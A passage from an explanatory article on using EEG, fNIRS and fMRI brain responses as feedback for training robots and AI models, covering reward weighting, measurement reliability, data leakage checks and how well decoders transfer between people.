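The result depends on how the software matched old recordings to new movements, which the thesis doesn't explain. The 12 people never saw the simulated arm approach the cereal box, so their brains couldn't have reacted to it. For the reward to depend on what the arm did, the software needed some way to choose at each step between replaying an "error" recording and a "correct" one. If a programmed rule did that, the rule already contained the judgement, and sending it through an EEG decoder only added mistakes. The experiment would then show that an algorithm can learn despite realistic EEG noise in its feedback, which is useful to know but isn't evidence that a viewer's brain can teach a robot something its programmers hadn't specified.

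Kim and colleagues used the same dataset and a similar simulated task, trained for longer, and varied the weight α. The table gives the average success rate and number of collisions.

| α | Success rate | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

The best weight was 0.3, and 0.5 was worse than no brain signal. In the thesis, the best weight was 0.7, the highest tested. Results varied so much between attempts that some of these differences may be due to chance (the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.38 for the sparse reward and 0.45 at the best weight). The researchers conclude that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but they report more collisions at 0.1 and 0.2 than with the sparse reward.

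At a weight of 0.5, the arm rarely succeeded but also collided least. The researchers suspect that the heavier weight amplified noise in the signal and made the arm too cautious. The formula may also have contributed. When α is 0.5, an arm that hovers harmlessly with p at 0.2 earns 0.15 a step, so after seven steps it has earned more than the reward for success in the invented episode above. Reaching the can means passing obstacles and risking a penalty. A signal that only marks mistakes gives an agent no reason to attempt anything difficult, so it must be combined with a task reward, and someone has to try several weights and measure success to find the right balance.

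There is better evidence that the EEG itself carries useful information. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tests this on three sets of recordings from people and robots. It compares a predictor that uses EEG with one given shuffled EEG, where each recording is paired with the wrong event, and with the same kind of predictor without EEG. Using EEG alone, the predictor ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 77, 76 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

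Correctly paired EEG outperformed shuffled EEG on all three datasets. Adding it also significantly improved predictions on the two datasets named after error-related potentials, but not on the third, where the predictor without EEG was already strong. So EEG can help recognise a robot's mistakes, at least when added to the predictors tested. Neither of the robot-arm experiments had people press a button when the robot went wrong, so they don't show whether EEG adds anything to button presses.

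### Slower signals and simpler games

Researchers at Tufts University have tried fNIRS instead. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the response it measures takes five to seven seconds to arrive, so it is better suited to detecting a stretch of good or bad performance than a single mistake.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* analysed data from 23 of the 25 people recruited. Participants watched or controlled an agent in three settings. A simulated robot had to place a cube, a spacecraft in Lunar Lander had to land between two flags, and a bird in Flappy Bird had to fly through gaps between pipes. When participants only watched, the agent started well and later began to choose bad actions. The decoder was used to predict from seconds of fNIRS data whether the agent was performing well.

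The decoder's average F1 score was 67 per cent for two levels of performance and 46 per cent for three, compared with about 50 and 33 per cent for guessing. F1 combines the share of cases the decoder finds with the share of its detections that are correct. On people whose data it hadn't seen in training, the decoder scored close to or below chance. An earlier paper from the group, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), reported 77 and 72 per cent for what appear to be the same recordings, so the result depends heavily on how they are analysed. Neither study used the brain responses to train an agent.

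Even 67 per cent may be too high. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of five to seven seconds, starting a new one every second or two, so neighbouring windows share most of their data. The paper doesn't say whether the split between training and test data kept overlapping windows together, which is necessary to prevent data leakage.

Keeping participants' attention was another difficulty. They described watching the Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird agents as "boring". An AI developer's raters might also get bored after reading a hundred answers on tax law, and the signal will weaken as they lose interest because it depends on them noticing mistakes.

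The group then used the robot recordings to train a simulated robot in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026). The robot learned from the recordings of 21 people, paired with the movements those people had watched or controlled, and nobody wore a headset during training. Unlike the replayed EEG, each recording was made during the movement it was used to judge.

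They tried the decoder's output in three places:

- The reward for each movement.
- The Q-value, which is the agent's estimate of the total future reward that will follow from an action.
- The replay priority, which determines how often the agent goes back over a stored movement while learning.

In each case, they adjusted the existing number x with the same formula:

n = (x + c · μ) · β

c is the decoder's confidence, μ is the value that x typically takes for movements in the predicted class, and β scales the result. If an action's Q-value is 2, the decoder is 70 per cent sure that the action was good, and good actions typically have a Q-value of 1, the new value is 2.7 when β is 1.

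Changing Q-values improved learning most. Changing replay priorities helped a little, and changing rewards made almost no difference. Adding the recordings no longer helped once the robot was succeeding in more than about 20 per cent of attempts.

The Tufts robot's learning method may explain why its weak result for rewards differs from those of the EEG experiments. The method, hindsight experience replay, treats a failed attempt as if the goal had been wherever the cube ended up. The robot can therefore learn from failures without human feedback, which removes much of the problem that a neural reward was supposed to solve. The standard version of the method also recalculates rewards when it relabels an attempt, which could erase the neural adjustment, although the paper doesn't discuss this.

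Santaniello and colleagues tested whether the signal mattered by randomly flipping some of the decoder's outputs. The more they flipped, the more the gains shrank towards the baseline. This shows that accurate judgements helped the robot, but not that the accuracy came from the brain. The researchers trained the decoder on all the participants' data and then used it on the same participants, and a decoder that had memorised some of the labels would pass the same test. Training a decoder on shuffled recordings would be a better check.

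The labels are also a problem for teaching an agent something new, because they measure how close each action was to what software that could already do the task would choose. A developer who already has such software could use its labels directly, without the brain data. As the researchers acknowledge, a participant might have judged the robot differently. To learn human preferences, the researchers would have to ask participants what they thought of the actions and use their answers as labels.

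### Wrong goal or unexpected method?

An error-related potential suggests that something was wrong but gives little indication of what. In *Neural Value Alignment: Human–AI Collaboration Under Goal–Action Ambiguity* (*IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*, August 2026), Xin Xu and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and Microsoft Research Asia tried to separate two kinds of mismatch.

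New Atlas' *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* illustrates the idea with a household robot. You ask for a drink, wanting water, but the robot brings coffee. It has the wrong goal, so your brain produces a reward prediction error. If the robot instead ignores the bottle of water beside you and fills a glass in the kitchen, you get what you wanted in a way you didn't expect, which produces a state prediction error.

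Both terms come from the theory of learning, where they have standard definitions:

reward prediction error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

state prediction error = 1 − P(s′ | s, a)

V(s) is the future reward someone expects from situation s, r is the reward that arrives, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ discounts later rewards. P is the probability the person gave to s′ after action a. If you thought the robot had a 10 per cent chance of going to the kitchen and it goes there, the state prediction error is 0.9.

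According to KAIST, people who watched an AI perform tasks showed different EEG patterns for state prediction errors and reward prediction errors, and a third pattern when both occurred together. A deep-learning decoder distinguished the patterns. The system keeps the goal and changes its method when it detects a state prediction error, and looks for a different goal after a reward prediction error.

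The evidence that this helps an AI adapt comes from simulations, according to KAIST and New Atlas. When a person's goal suddenly changed, an agent with both signals adapted faster than one with a single signal or one that only observed behaviour. In a simulation, though, the researchers choose how reliable the brain signal is. KAIST's announcement gives neither the decoder's accuracy nor the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how much of the advantage would remain with real EEG during a task.

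The distinction would be useful for chatbots, because misunderstanding a question and answering it in an odd way need different corrections. But a state prediction error measures surprise, whether good or bad. If a robot finds a quicker route to the water than you knew about, the error is just as large as when it takes a pointless detour. A system that changed its method after every surprise would therefore abandon some methods that were better than the user expected.

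### A driving reward without a headset

These experiments all use recorded brain signals, but *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, uses predicted ones. The researchers used EEG to measure how 20 people in a realistic driving simulator responded to sudden changes on the road. They trained a neural network to predict the strength of that response from the visual scene alone, then added its prediction to the reward for a self-driving agent. They report that the agent became better at avoiding collisions.

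Training a chatbot would probably need the same arrangement. The supplement to *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling* reports that the network averaged 82 per cent accuracy and processed 204 images a second, fast enough to run throughout training. With a single image instead of a short sequence, accuracy fell only to 80 per cent.

Once trained, however, the network takes in a view of the road and outputs a number, much as a network trained directly to recognise sudden hazards would. EEG might still grade hazards by how strongly drivers react, which a label of "hazard" or "no hazard" would miss. To show that this matters, the researchers would need to compare their reward with one from an ordinary hazard detector. A strong response may also come from something harmless, such as a pigeon taking off in front of the car.

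### Why long answers are harder

Error decoders need the timing of a mistake to find the brain's response to it. When a robot drops a can, the response follows within half a second, so the software can select the right part of the recording. Timing is harder to determine when someone is reading, because their eyes move several times a second, skip words and jump back. Eye tracking can show when someone read a word, but the word may not seem wrong until the end of the sentence, or until the reader remembers something that contradicts it.

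Some faults don't occur at any particular point in an output. If an answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction with alcohol, the reader's brain has no word to react to. An essay can also be dull or badly organised without containing any sentence that a reader would call a mistake.

Errors in text are also rare compared with the number of words. Suppose that a decoder catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 20 per cent of everything else. If a quarter of a robot's movements are mistakes, 57 per cent of the movements it flags will be mistakes. In a 300-word answer with one false word, the same decoder will raise about 60 false alarms, and only a little over 1 per cent of its alarms will be correct. Even a decoder that caught 95 per cent of errors and wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of other words would raise about 15 false alarms per answer. Judging whole sentences would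 reduce the number of false alarms but make the timing less precise, and precise timing was the main reason to use EEG.

Zhu and colleagues avoided most of these problems in their hallucination study by showing one word at a time and choosing sentences with a known error. But half the sentences were false, and readers had just seen the pictures that proved them false. Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has no such picture to check it against.

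Preferences are even less like robot errors. Donoso points out that researchers have used error and reward signals to guide robots but have made little use of the brain's more complex judgements of value. An experimenter can have a robot drop a can and know that nearly everyone will see it as a mistake. It is much harder to write a paragraph that nearly everyone will find slightly condescending.

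A language model's closest equivalent to a robot's mistake is probably a wrong action on a computer. If an agent opens the wrong file or presses the wrong button while its user watches, the error is sudden and visible, and the software can record its exact time. EEG could detect that the user noticed. However, an error-related potential requires someone to be watching, and people often use these agents so that they can do something else.

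## How much does noise reduce the value of a neural rating?

Two recordings of the same person reading the same answer will differ. Some of the difference comes from outside the brain. A blink can shift the voltage at the forehead by around 100 microvolts, many times the size of an error-related potential. Tension in the jaw and brow adds fast activity in the beta and gamma bands, where some researchers look for signs of liking. The cap sits slightly differently in each session, and sweat and drying gel change the electrodes' contact with the skin. Software can remove much of this noise. But if a reader frowns at bad answers, the decoder may learn to detect the frown, which a webcam could record more cheaply.

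Breathing, heartbeat and small head movements alter the fMRI signal. Because the blood response is slow, researchers also have to space the answers out or estimate how much the responses to them overlap. Attention drifts with either method, so a person probably takes in less of the fortieth answer than of the fourth.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Reliability is the share of variation in a measurement that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. Write a recording as x = t + e, where t is the part that recurs and e is noise. The reliability of x is then the variance of t divided by the variance of x. Random noise doesn't change how the brain response and the rating vary together, but it makes each of them more variable. A correlation divides by that variability, so it shrinks:

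observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose a reader's lasting reaction to an answer correlates at 0.5 with their considered opinion of it. If the recording has a reliability of 0.4 and the rating 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.7), or about 0.26. The recording then explains 7 per cent of the variation in ratings, instead of the 25 per cent it would explain without noise.

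Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation. That estimate shows how strong the correlation might be with a better instrument, but a developer would have to train on the noisy recordings.

Weaker correlations also take more data to detect. Mattoni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response*, consider a true correlation of 0.3 between a brain measure and a behavioural measure with a reliability of 0.8. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it requires 361 people if the brain measure's reliability is 0.3, and 1,087 if it is 0.1. Their figure of 53 people for a brain measure with a reliability of 0.8 is a mistake, since the formula gives about 134 and even perfect measures would need about 85.

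### Reliable about people or about answers?

Most published reliability figures for fMRI describe differences between people. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, pooled 90 experiments in which about 1,000 people repeated a task in the scanner. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which for two sessions is

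ICC = (B − E) / (B + E)

B measures how much people's averages differ from one another, and E measures how inconsistent people are between sessions. The ICC is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to the others, and around 0 if results from the first session don't help predict results from the second.

The average ICC was 0.397 in experiments that reported all their values and 0.705 in those that reported only values above some threshold, which shows how much selective reporting can inflate apparent reliability. Elliott and colleagues then analysed two newer sets of scans, from 45 and 20 people. The average ICCs were 0.25 and 0.31 in the brain regions that each task was designed to activate. Measurements of the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, had ICCs of around 0.95, so the scanners themselves did not cause the low reliability. In the pooled experiments,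 deep regions were less reliable than the cortex, which is a problem for using the nucleus accumbens, a deep region.

Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) replied that reliability depends on what is measured. Their preprint, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, points to studies that combined activity from many places in the brain into one pattern instead of averaging over a region. Reliability over short intervals exceeded 0.75 in eight studies of pain and a large study of emotional images. These patterns may also work better than single regions for AI ratings, though pain is a much stronger experience than mild annoyance at a paragraph.

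Better data processing seems to help less. Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack (2024), in *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates*, analysed a common reward task in 240 ways, using three groups of 60 to 119 people. Even the best median ICCs were between 0.43 and 0.55. Reliability improved when they compared the reward cue with rest instead of with a neutral cue, but the result was harder to interpret because a comparison with rest also includes the response to seeing any cue, which may be reliable but unrelated to reward.

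However, a developer needs to know how reliably recordings distinguish between answers, while an ICC between people measures how reliably they distinguish between people. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's brains both respond 0.4 units more to answer A than to answer B, every time. On Monday, Ana's responses are stronger than Ben's overall, and on Thursday they are weaker. Their recordings would distinguish A from B perfectly, even though they'd be useless for telling Ana from Ben. Something similar happened in Elliott and colleagues' newer data, where every task activated its target region in the group as a whole despite the low ICCs. Peer Community In, a peer-review service, likewise describes group maps for the reward task as reasonably reliable and individual levels of activation as consistently unreliable.

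Averaging over many trials and people removes most of the noise, so a robust group average does not show that a single neural response to one answer is reliable. The relevant figure is how consistently one person's brain distinguishes between items.

### One look at one item

*Assessing consumer demand with noisy neural measurements* (Webb, Mehta and Levy, 2021) addresses this problem using data from an existing fMRI experiment on consumer choice. The 12 participants looked at pictures of 20 items, including films, books, posters and lottery tickets, and thought about what each was worth to them. They saw each item 12 times over about 45 minutes. After leaving the scanner, they chose one item from every possible pair, twice.

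In their 2019 manuscript, Webb and colleagues analysed 11 of these people, the only ones with data from every brain region required. For each person, they averaged 11 of the 12 responses to each item. Even then, noise made up 53 per cent of the variance in the medial prefrontal cortex and 54 per cent in the ventral striatum, so the reliability of the average was only about 0.47. The participants' choices were much steadier, changing on just 9 per cent of the repeated pairs.

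The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k measurements when each has a reliability of R₁:

R_k = k · R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) · R₁)

Solving it for R₁ gives a reliability of about 0.07 for one look at one item. The table shows the effect averaging would have, starting from that value. The last column uses the earlier example, with a true correlation of 0.5 and a rating reliability of 0.7.

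| Looks averaged | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

A researcher who showed each item once would need about 640 items to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation. Showing 20 pictures 50 times each would take more than three hours for the scanning alone.

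The EEG studies of AI outputs report decoding accuracy instead of reliability, but accuracy implies a minimum reliability. If the decoder's scores for two equally common classes form bell curves of equal width, the share of variation in the scores that comes from the class is

z² / (1 + z²)

where z is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share of its area equal to the accuracy. An accuracy of 54 per cent, as in the experiment on generated faces, gives about 0.01. An accuracy of 60 per cent gives 0.06, close to the figure for one look in the scanner, and 80.7 per cent, the accuracy for satisfaction with images, gives 0.43. The true reliability could be higher, because scores can also recur for reasons unrelated to the class. It could also be lower if data leakage inflated the accuracy.

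The range is wide because the tasks differ. An obvious fault in an image probably causes a much larger neural response than a subtle difference between two good answers, and the image study also discarded ambiguous verdicts. A reliability figure from one kind of output may therefore not hold for another.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every repetition measures the same thing, with fresh noise each time. Pictures of posters may come close to meeting this assumption, but a joke is less funny on the tenth reading and a false claim is less surprising. Repetitions in one session also share some sources of noise, such as a badly fitting electrode or a headache, and averaging doesn't remove shared noise.

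### A good mood or a good answer?

Some of the variation between sessions comes from real day-to-day changes in the person being scanned. Mattoni and colleagues scanned four people about twice a week while they did tasks with cash rewards, and obtained 44 usable sessions. The reliability of the reward response between sessions was very low, and measurement error did not explain it. For one participant, mood and alertness explained as much as 31 per cent of the variation. Thinking about a happy memory while listening to music also slightly raised participants' responses when they anticipated a reward.

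An answer could therefore get a higher neural score because the rater had slept well. For measurements that fluctuate like this, *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* recommends comparing two halves of the same session instead of two sessions weeks apart. A developer could also compare answers only within a session. If both answers in a pair get the same boost from the rater's good mood, subtracting one neural response from the other removes the boost.

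Subtraction has a cost, though, because the noise in both recordings remains. If the two responses have the same reliability R and variance, and a correlation of c across pairs, the reliability of their difference is

(R − c) / (1 − c)

If R is 0.7 and c is 0.5, this is only 0.4. Elliott and colleagues say that using such differences is one reason standard fMRI measures are unreliable.

### Can other brain regions help remove the noise?

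To correct for noise, Webb and colleagues used the noise that several brain regions share. They picked one region in the visual cortex and one in the posterior insula, neither of which predicted what people chose. Activity in these regions still correlated with activity in the two value regions, at about 0.3 to 0.4. If all four regions are unusually active during the same look, some of the extra activity in the value regions is probably noise, and a statistical model can discount it.

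They estimated the model from choices between the 15 ordinary goods, then predicted choices involving the lottery tickets. The table compares a simple model with two that allow for noise. The pseudo-R² measures how well a model predicts choices, and higher values are better.

| Model | Pseudo-R² on new choices | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores noise | 0.011 | 460.8 |
| Allows for a lasting error in each item's measurement | 0.424 | 451.9 |
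| Also uses the two control regions | 0.437 | 438.2 |

Pseudo-R² rose sharply because the second model takes into account that someone who undervalues an item in one choice will probably undervalue it in the next, so it fits a whole series of choices much better. The rise does not mean that the brain data became informative, since the model's individual predictions were only 2 per cent closer to the truth. The control regions reduced the error by another 3 per cent and improved predictions for eight of the 11 people.

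A region that responds to the noise but not to the content would be harder to find for a chatbot's answers. Activity in the visual cortex depends on how much text is on the screen, and raters often prefer longer answers. Using the visual cortex as a control would therefore remove part of the response to length along with the noise. A developer who wanted to reduce the preference for length might welcome that, but the adjustment would then correct for more than noise.

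### What a weak signal adds to a label

Suppose a rater picks the better of two answers 75 per cent of the time and a decoder does so 60 per cent of the time, where "better" is judged by some outside standard, such as the rater's own opinion after a week's thought. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that each answer is equally likely to be the better one.

The label and the neural rating are both right in 45 per cent of cases (0.75 × 0.60) and both wrong in 10 per cent (0.25 × 0.40). When they agree, the label is therefore right 82 per cent of the time (0.45 / 0.55). They disagree in the remaining 45 per cent of cases, and the label is right in 67 per cent of those (0.30 / 0.45).

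Since 67 per cent is still more than half, the developer should keep the label even when the decoder disagrees. The decoder never changes a label, so accuracy stays at 75 per cent. The gain comes from giving doubtful labels less weight. In place of the usual penalty of −ln P, the developer can use

−[c · ln P + (1 − c) · ln(1 − P)]

where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the rater's choice, and c is 0.82 or 0.67 depending on whether the decoder agreed.

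A perfect label would provide one bit of information about which answer is better. The label alone provides 0.19 bits, and the label and decoder together provide 0.21, about 12 per cent more. In the terms Lewis and colleagues use, a recording is worth very roughly 0.12 of a label. If it costs more than that fraction of a label's price, the developer would do better to buy more labels.

Three such decoders must all disagree with the rater's label before it is more likely to be wrong than right. The odds that the label is correct start at 3 to 1 (0.75 / 0.25), and each decoder that disagrees divides them by 1.5 (0.60 / 0.40). The odds are still 1.33 to 1 after two disagreements, but fall to 0.89 to 1 after three. All three decoders disagree with the label in about 10 per cent of cases, and changing those labels raises accuracy from 75 to only 75.6 per cent. Three electrodes on the same head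 would not count as three independent decoders, because they share most of their noise.

If a decoder gave a probability instead of a yes or no, its output alone could occasionally be strong enough to outweigh the rater's choice. With the same bell curves as before, this would happen in about one pair in 80 and would raise accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

### When the decoder repeats the rater's mistakes

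The errors of the rater and the decoder are rarely independent, because the decoder usually learns from the rater's own labels. Suppose that the decoder reproduces the label 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the label is right. It then picks the better answer in 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60 per cent of cases, as in the previous example. But the label is right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the decoder agrees with it, so the decoder adds no information about which answer is better.

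A researcher who tested this decoder against the rater's labels would report 70 per cent accuracy. The independent decoder would score only 55 per cent on the same test, even though it is the useful one. Developers who choose decoders by how well they predict labels may therefore select for the wrong quality.

The same thing can happen when something else influences both the label and the recording. Longer answers take more time to read, which changes the EEG, and they also tend to win comparisons. An answer about a plane crash may be arousing without being good, and a rater may mistake the arousal for quality. In both cases, the decoder will support the label most strongly where the rater is wrong.

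Preparing to press a button is another shared influence. If raters always use the left hand to choose the answer on the left, activity over the motor areas will differ between the two choices. This preparation can begin a second or more before the movement, so ending the recording 0.3 seconds before the press, as Zhang and colleagues did with their images, removes only part of it. Leaving out the electrodes over the motor areas made little difference in their study. A simple way to prevent this problem is to tell raters which button means which answer only after they have finished reading.

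### Checks that would expose false success

Data leakage can come from sessions as well as outputs, so a researcher also has to keep all of a session's recordings in either the training set or the test set. Suppose a rater is satisfied with 70 per cent of answers in the morning and 40 per cent in the evening. A decoder that can distinguish the sessions, perhaps because the cap has moved, could label every morning recording "satisfied" and every evening one "unsatisfied". It would be right 65 per cent of the time without detecting anything about the answers, but this method would fail on a new session.

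Researchers can also check the decoder by retraining it on shuffled recordings, but they need to shuffle within each session. The decoder from the last example will then still reach 65 per cent, which shows that its accuracy never depended on the answers. If they shuffle across sessions, accuracy will drop to about 55 per cent, the overall share of satisfied ratings, and the real recordings will wrongly seem to contain ten points' worth of information about the answers.

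The baseline without brain data should include everything else a developer could easily collect, such as the text, its length and the time the rater took. Adding the eye-movement and muscle-activity channels to this baseline would show whether the brain data itself contributed anything.

A decoder that copies the rater's mistakes could pass all of these checks as long as the rater's labels remain the standard. Researchers can detect this only with an outcome from outside the rating session, such as an expert's verdict. They need this outcome only for a test set, so it can cost much more per answer than an ordinary label. They would then check whether the labels the decoder flagged as doubtful were wrong more often than the rest.

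## How far does one person's brain response speak for other people?

Recordings of two people's brain responses to the same answer would differ even without noise. The two may have the same reaction but produce different signals because their skulls and brains have different shapes, or one may like the answer and the other dislike it. A decoder for many people has to ignore differences in anatomy and keep differences of opinion, but the two are often hard to tell apart.

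### One reaction, different signals

Write the voltages at person i's electrodes as

x = A_i · s + e

Here s is the activity of sources in the brain, e is noise, and A_i is a matrix that gives the strength of each source at each electrode. A_i depends on the thickness of the skull, the folds of the cortex and the position of the cap. Suppose that satisfaction raises the voltage at electrode 1 in one reader but at electrode 2 in another, whose cortex folds at a different angle. A decoder trained on the first reader to use the voltage at electrode 1 will not detect satisfaction in the second.

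Researchers measure the loss by training a decoder on everyone except one person, testing it on that person, and repeating this for each participant. *LAtte* (2026) gives such results for EEG-TCNet, a small neural network that recognises real or imagined movements. On a dataset with four classes, the network was 91.8 per cent accurate when trained on the same person's data and 60.6 per cent accurate on someone new. On a dataset with two classes, accuracy fell only from 86.7 to 80.6 per cent. Guessing would score 25 and 50 per cent respectively, so the network lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing on the first dataset and about a sixth on the second.

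These averages don't show how widely accuracy varies between people. In *Temporal Context and Architecture* (2026), the better of two networks averaged 55.9 per cent on people it hadn't seen, but its accuracy in individual tests ranged from 21 to 100 per cent. Chance may explain some of that range if the tests were short. Even so, a developer who used one decoder for all raters could get good estimates for some people and useless ones for others.

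The usual remedy is to calibrate the decoder by recording labelled examples from the new person and adjusting it to fit them. On the four-class dataset, training on a person's own data raised accuracy by 31 percentage points, but each participant had to perform hundreds of movements on cue. Researchers can't collect labelled examples of satisfaction this way, because people can't feel satisfied on cue.

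Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Decoding in Context*, note that calibration can be lengthy, and that more recordings from the same few people don't necessarily make up for a lack of variety. Their system avoids retraining by giving a fixed model some labelled recordings as examples and having it classify new ones, but someone still has to supply the labels. Across ten datasets, the system had a higher average accuracy than the eleven other methods compared.

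Alignment doesn't need labels. One common method transforms each recording into

x̃ = C_i^(−1/2) · x

where C_i holds the average covariances between person i's electrodes. Afterwards, everyone's electrodes have the same average strength and are uncorrelated on average. This removes some effects of the skull and the cap, but it doesn't show which of the remaining patterns means that this person is satisfied.

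Alignment can also erase real differences between people. If one reader's responses are half the size of another's, putting both on the same scale is correct when the cause is her thicker skull, but it hides a real difference when the cause is that she cares half as much about the answers. The risk is greater with some fMRI methods, in which researchers show everyone the same film and then rotate each person's activity patterns until they match the others' as closely as possible. This partly removes any real differences in how people reacted to the film, along with the differences in anatomy.

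### What can pretrained models recover?

Researchers hope that models trained on EEG from many people will need less calibration. These models, often called EEG foundation models, typically learn by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled recordings, and researchers then adapt them to a task.

Aristimunha, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *EEG Foundation Challenge*, set up an unusually large public test of how well decoders transfer between people. They used 128-electrode recordings from more than 3,000 people aged 5 to 21, and tested the entries on people who were not in the training data. In one task, contestants had to predict from two seconds of EEG how quickly someone responded to a change in contrast on a screen. The score is the typical error divided by the standard deviation of the response times. Guessing the average every time scores 1, and a perfect decoder scores 0. The share of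 variation explained is

1 − score²

According to the 2025 NeurIPS EEG competition's *Final Leaderboard*, the winning team scored 0.887, which means it explained about 21 per cent of the variation, and the runner-up explained 17 per cent. In a second task, predicting a mental-health score, the best entry explained only 4 per cent. The organisers had failed to shuffle the test samples, so some teams exploited the fact that neighbouring samples probably came from the same person. Even with that help, only three teams scored below 0.99.

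The 21 per cent may overstate how well the decoder read individual responses. Young children generally respond more slowly than adults, and EEG changes with age, so a decoder can improve its score by identifying slow people without distinguishing their slower responses from their faster ones. Similarly, a decoder used for AI ratings could identify a generous rater without identifying which answer she prefers. The two seconds of EEG also began half a second after the stimulus, so many recordings may have included the button press itself.

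In *Zero-Shot Neural Priors for Generalizable Cross-Subject and Cross-Task EEG Decoding*, Jean Jacques, Fonya and colleagues (2026) tried several networks on the same response-time task. Two standard networks scored 0.999 or worse (lower is better), about the same as guessing the average, while a pretrained model called BENDR scored 0.980. The researchers describe BENDR as the first of their models to beat guessing, but in their results a network without pretraining also did so, scoring 0.983. They also tuned the models on the same people whose data produced these scores, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

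Benchmark results differ on the value of pretraining, partly because that value depends on how much labelled data is available. In *Scaling EEG foundation models on VSC*, Yang describes a comparison by the developers of the model that won the response-time task. Pretrained models did well with plenty of labelled data, but did not consistently beat small networks when labels were scarce or the transfer was difficult. In *EEG-FM-Compass*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 pretrained models on 13 datasets and found that specialist models trained from scratch remained competitive.

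Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*. They compared 30 pretrained models with 25 others on 57 tasks, and the pretrained models usually performed better. However, pretraining improved on training the same network from scratch by an average of only 0.4 per cent with 2 per cent of the labelled data, compared with 8.2 per cent with all of it. Pretraining helped least when labels were scarce, which is when a developer would most want it to replace calibration.

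Chen and colleagues also increased the pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours. Performance rose by 4.2 percentage points on new people and by 6.7 points when the same people appeared in training and testing. A fifty-fold increase is between five and six doublings, so each doubling added about three-quarters of a point on average for new people.

The signals most relevant to AI ratings are among the hardest to transfer from one person to another. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten pretrained models, mostly on people who weren't in their training data. Especially difficult tasks included detecting error-related potentials, estimating how aroused someone was and identifying what kind of image they were looking at. On one emotion dataset, most of the models stopped improving after about 5 per cent of the training examples. The fNIRS decoders used to rate an agent's performance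 also had difficulty transferring between people.

### Who is missing from the recordings?

EEG electrodes need good contact with the scalp, which is harder to achieve through thick, tightly curled or braided hair. Dark hair and skin pigment absorb some of the light that fNIRS uses. Researchers may exclude people for these reasons or discard their recordings. Poor contact across much of the head could also make a decoder fail. When Lu and colleagues blanked out 60 or 80 per cent of the electrodes, most models fell to near-chance accuracy. A developer who kept only raters whose signals decoded well might therefore be selecting partly by hair type.

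MRI studies exclude some people. Genevsky and colleagues screened out volunteers with metal in their bodies or a history of neurological disorders, and screened for psychotropic drug use. They scanned 77 people for the crowdfunding and video experiments but analysed only 65, after dropping those who moved their heads too much or had not given full demographic details. These precautions are sensible in a scanner, but they leave some patients' views out of the data.

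Dolan's *Neuroforecasting* (2025) raises the possibility of "neural superforecasters", people whose brain activity consistently predicts the market better than others' does. Finding them would make scanning cheaper. But if a developer picks people because their responses match the majority's, people with unusual reactions will rarely qualify.

### How closely do two people's responses agree?

Better decoders can't make people react alike. The 2025 crowdfunding experiment gives some idea of how much their reactions have in common. Genevsky and colleagues reported an agreement of 0.441 between people's nucleus accumbens responses to the 36 projects, with an F value of 1.82. F compares the variation between projects with the variation left over from noise and personal differences. For k people, it gives two reliabilities:

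reliability of the group's average = (F − 1) / F

reliability of one person's response = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

With 32 people, the formula for the average gives 0.45, close to the published 0.441, while the formula for a single person gives 0.025. If 0.441 described one person, F would have to be about 26. The other three published agreement figures also fit the formula for the average to within 0.01. The published figures therefore seem to describe the average, but this is an inference because the article doesn't state which kind of reliability it reports. The figures below are calculations from the published values, not reported results.

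Working back from 0.441 with the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.024 for one person. The last column of the table shows how often the measured responses would put two randomly chosen projects in the same order as the average response of a very large population, assuming the responses follow bell curves.

| People averaged | Reliability | Pairs in the population's order |
|---|---|---|
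| 1 | 0.024 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 32 | 0.44 | 73% |
| 162 | 0.80 | 85% |

In the video experiment, the same calculation gives a reliability of 0.020 for one person, and about 190 people for a reliability of 0.8.

On the same assumption, two people's brain responses to the film projects would put a random pair of them in the same order only 51 per cent of the time, whereas OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. The labellers were judging different material, but the gap suggests that one person's scan is a much weaker guide to other people's preferences than one person's click.

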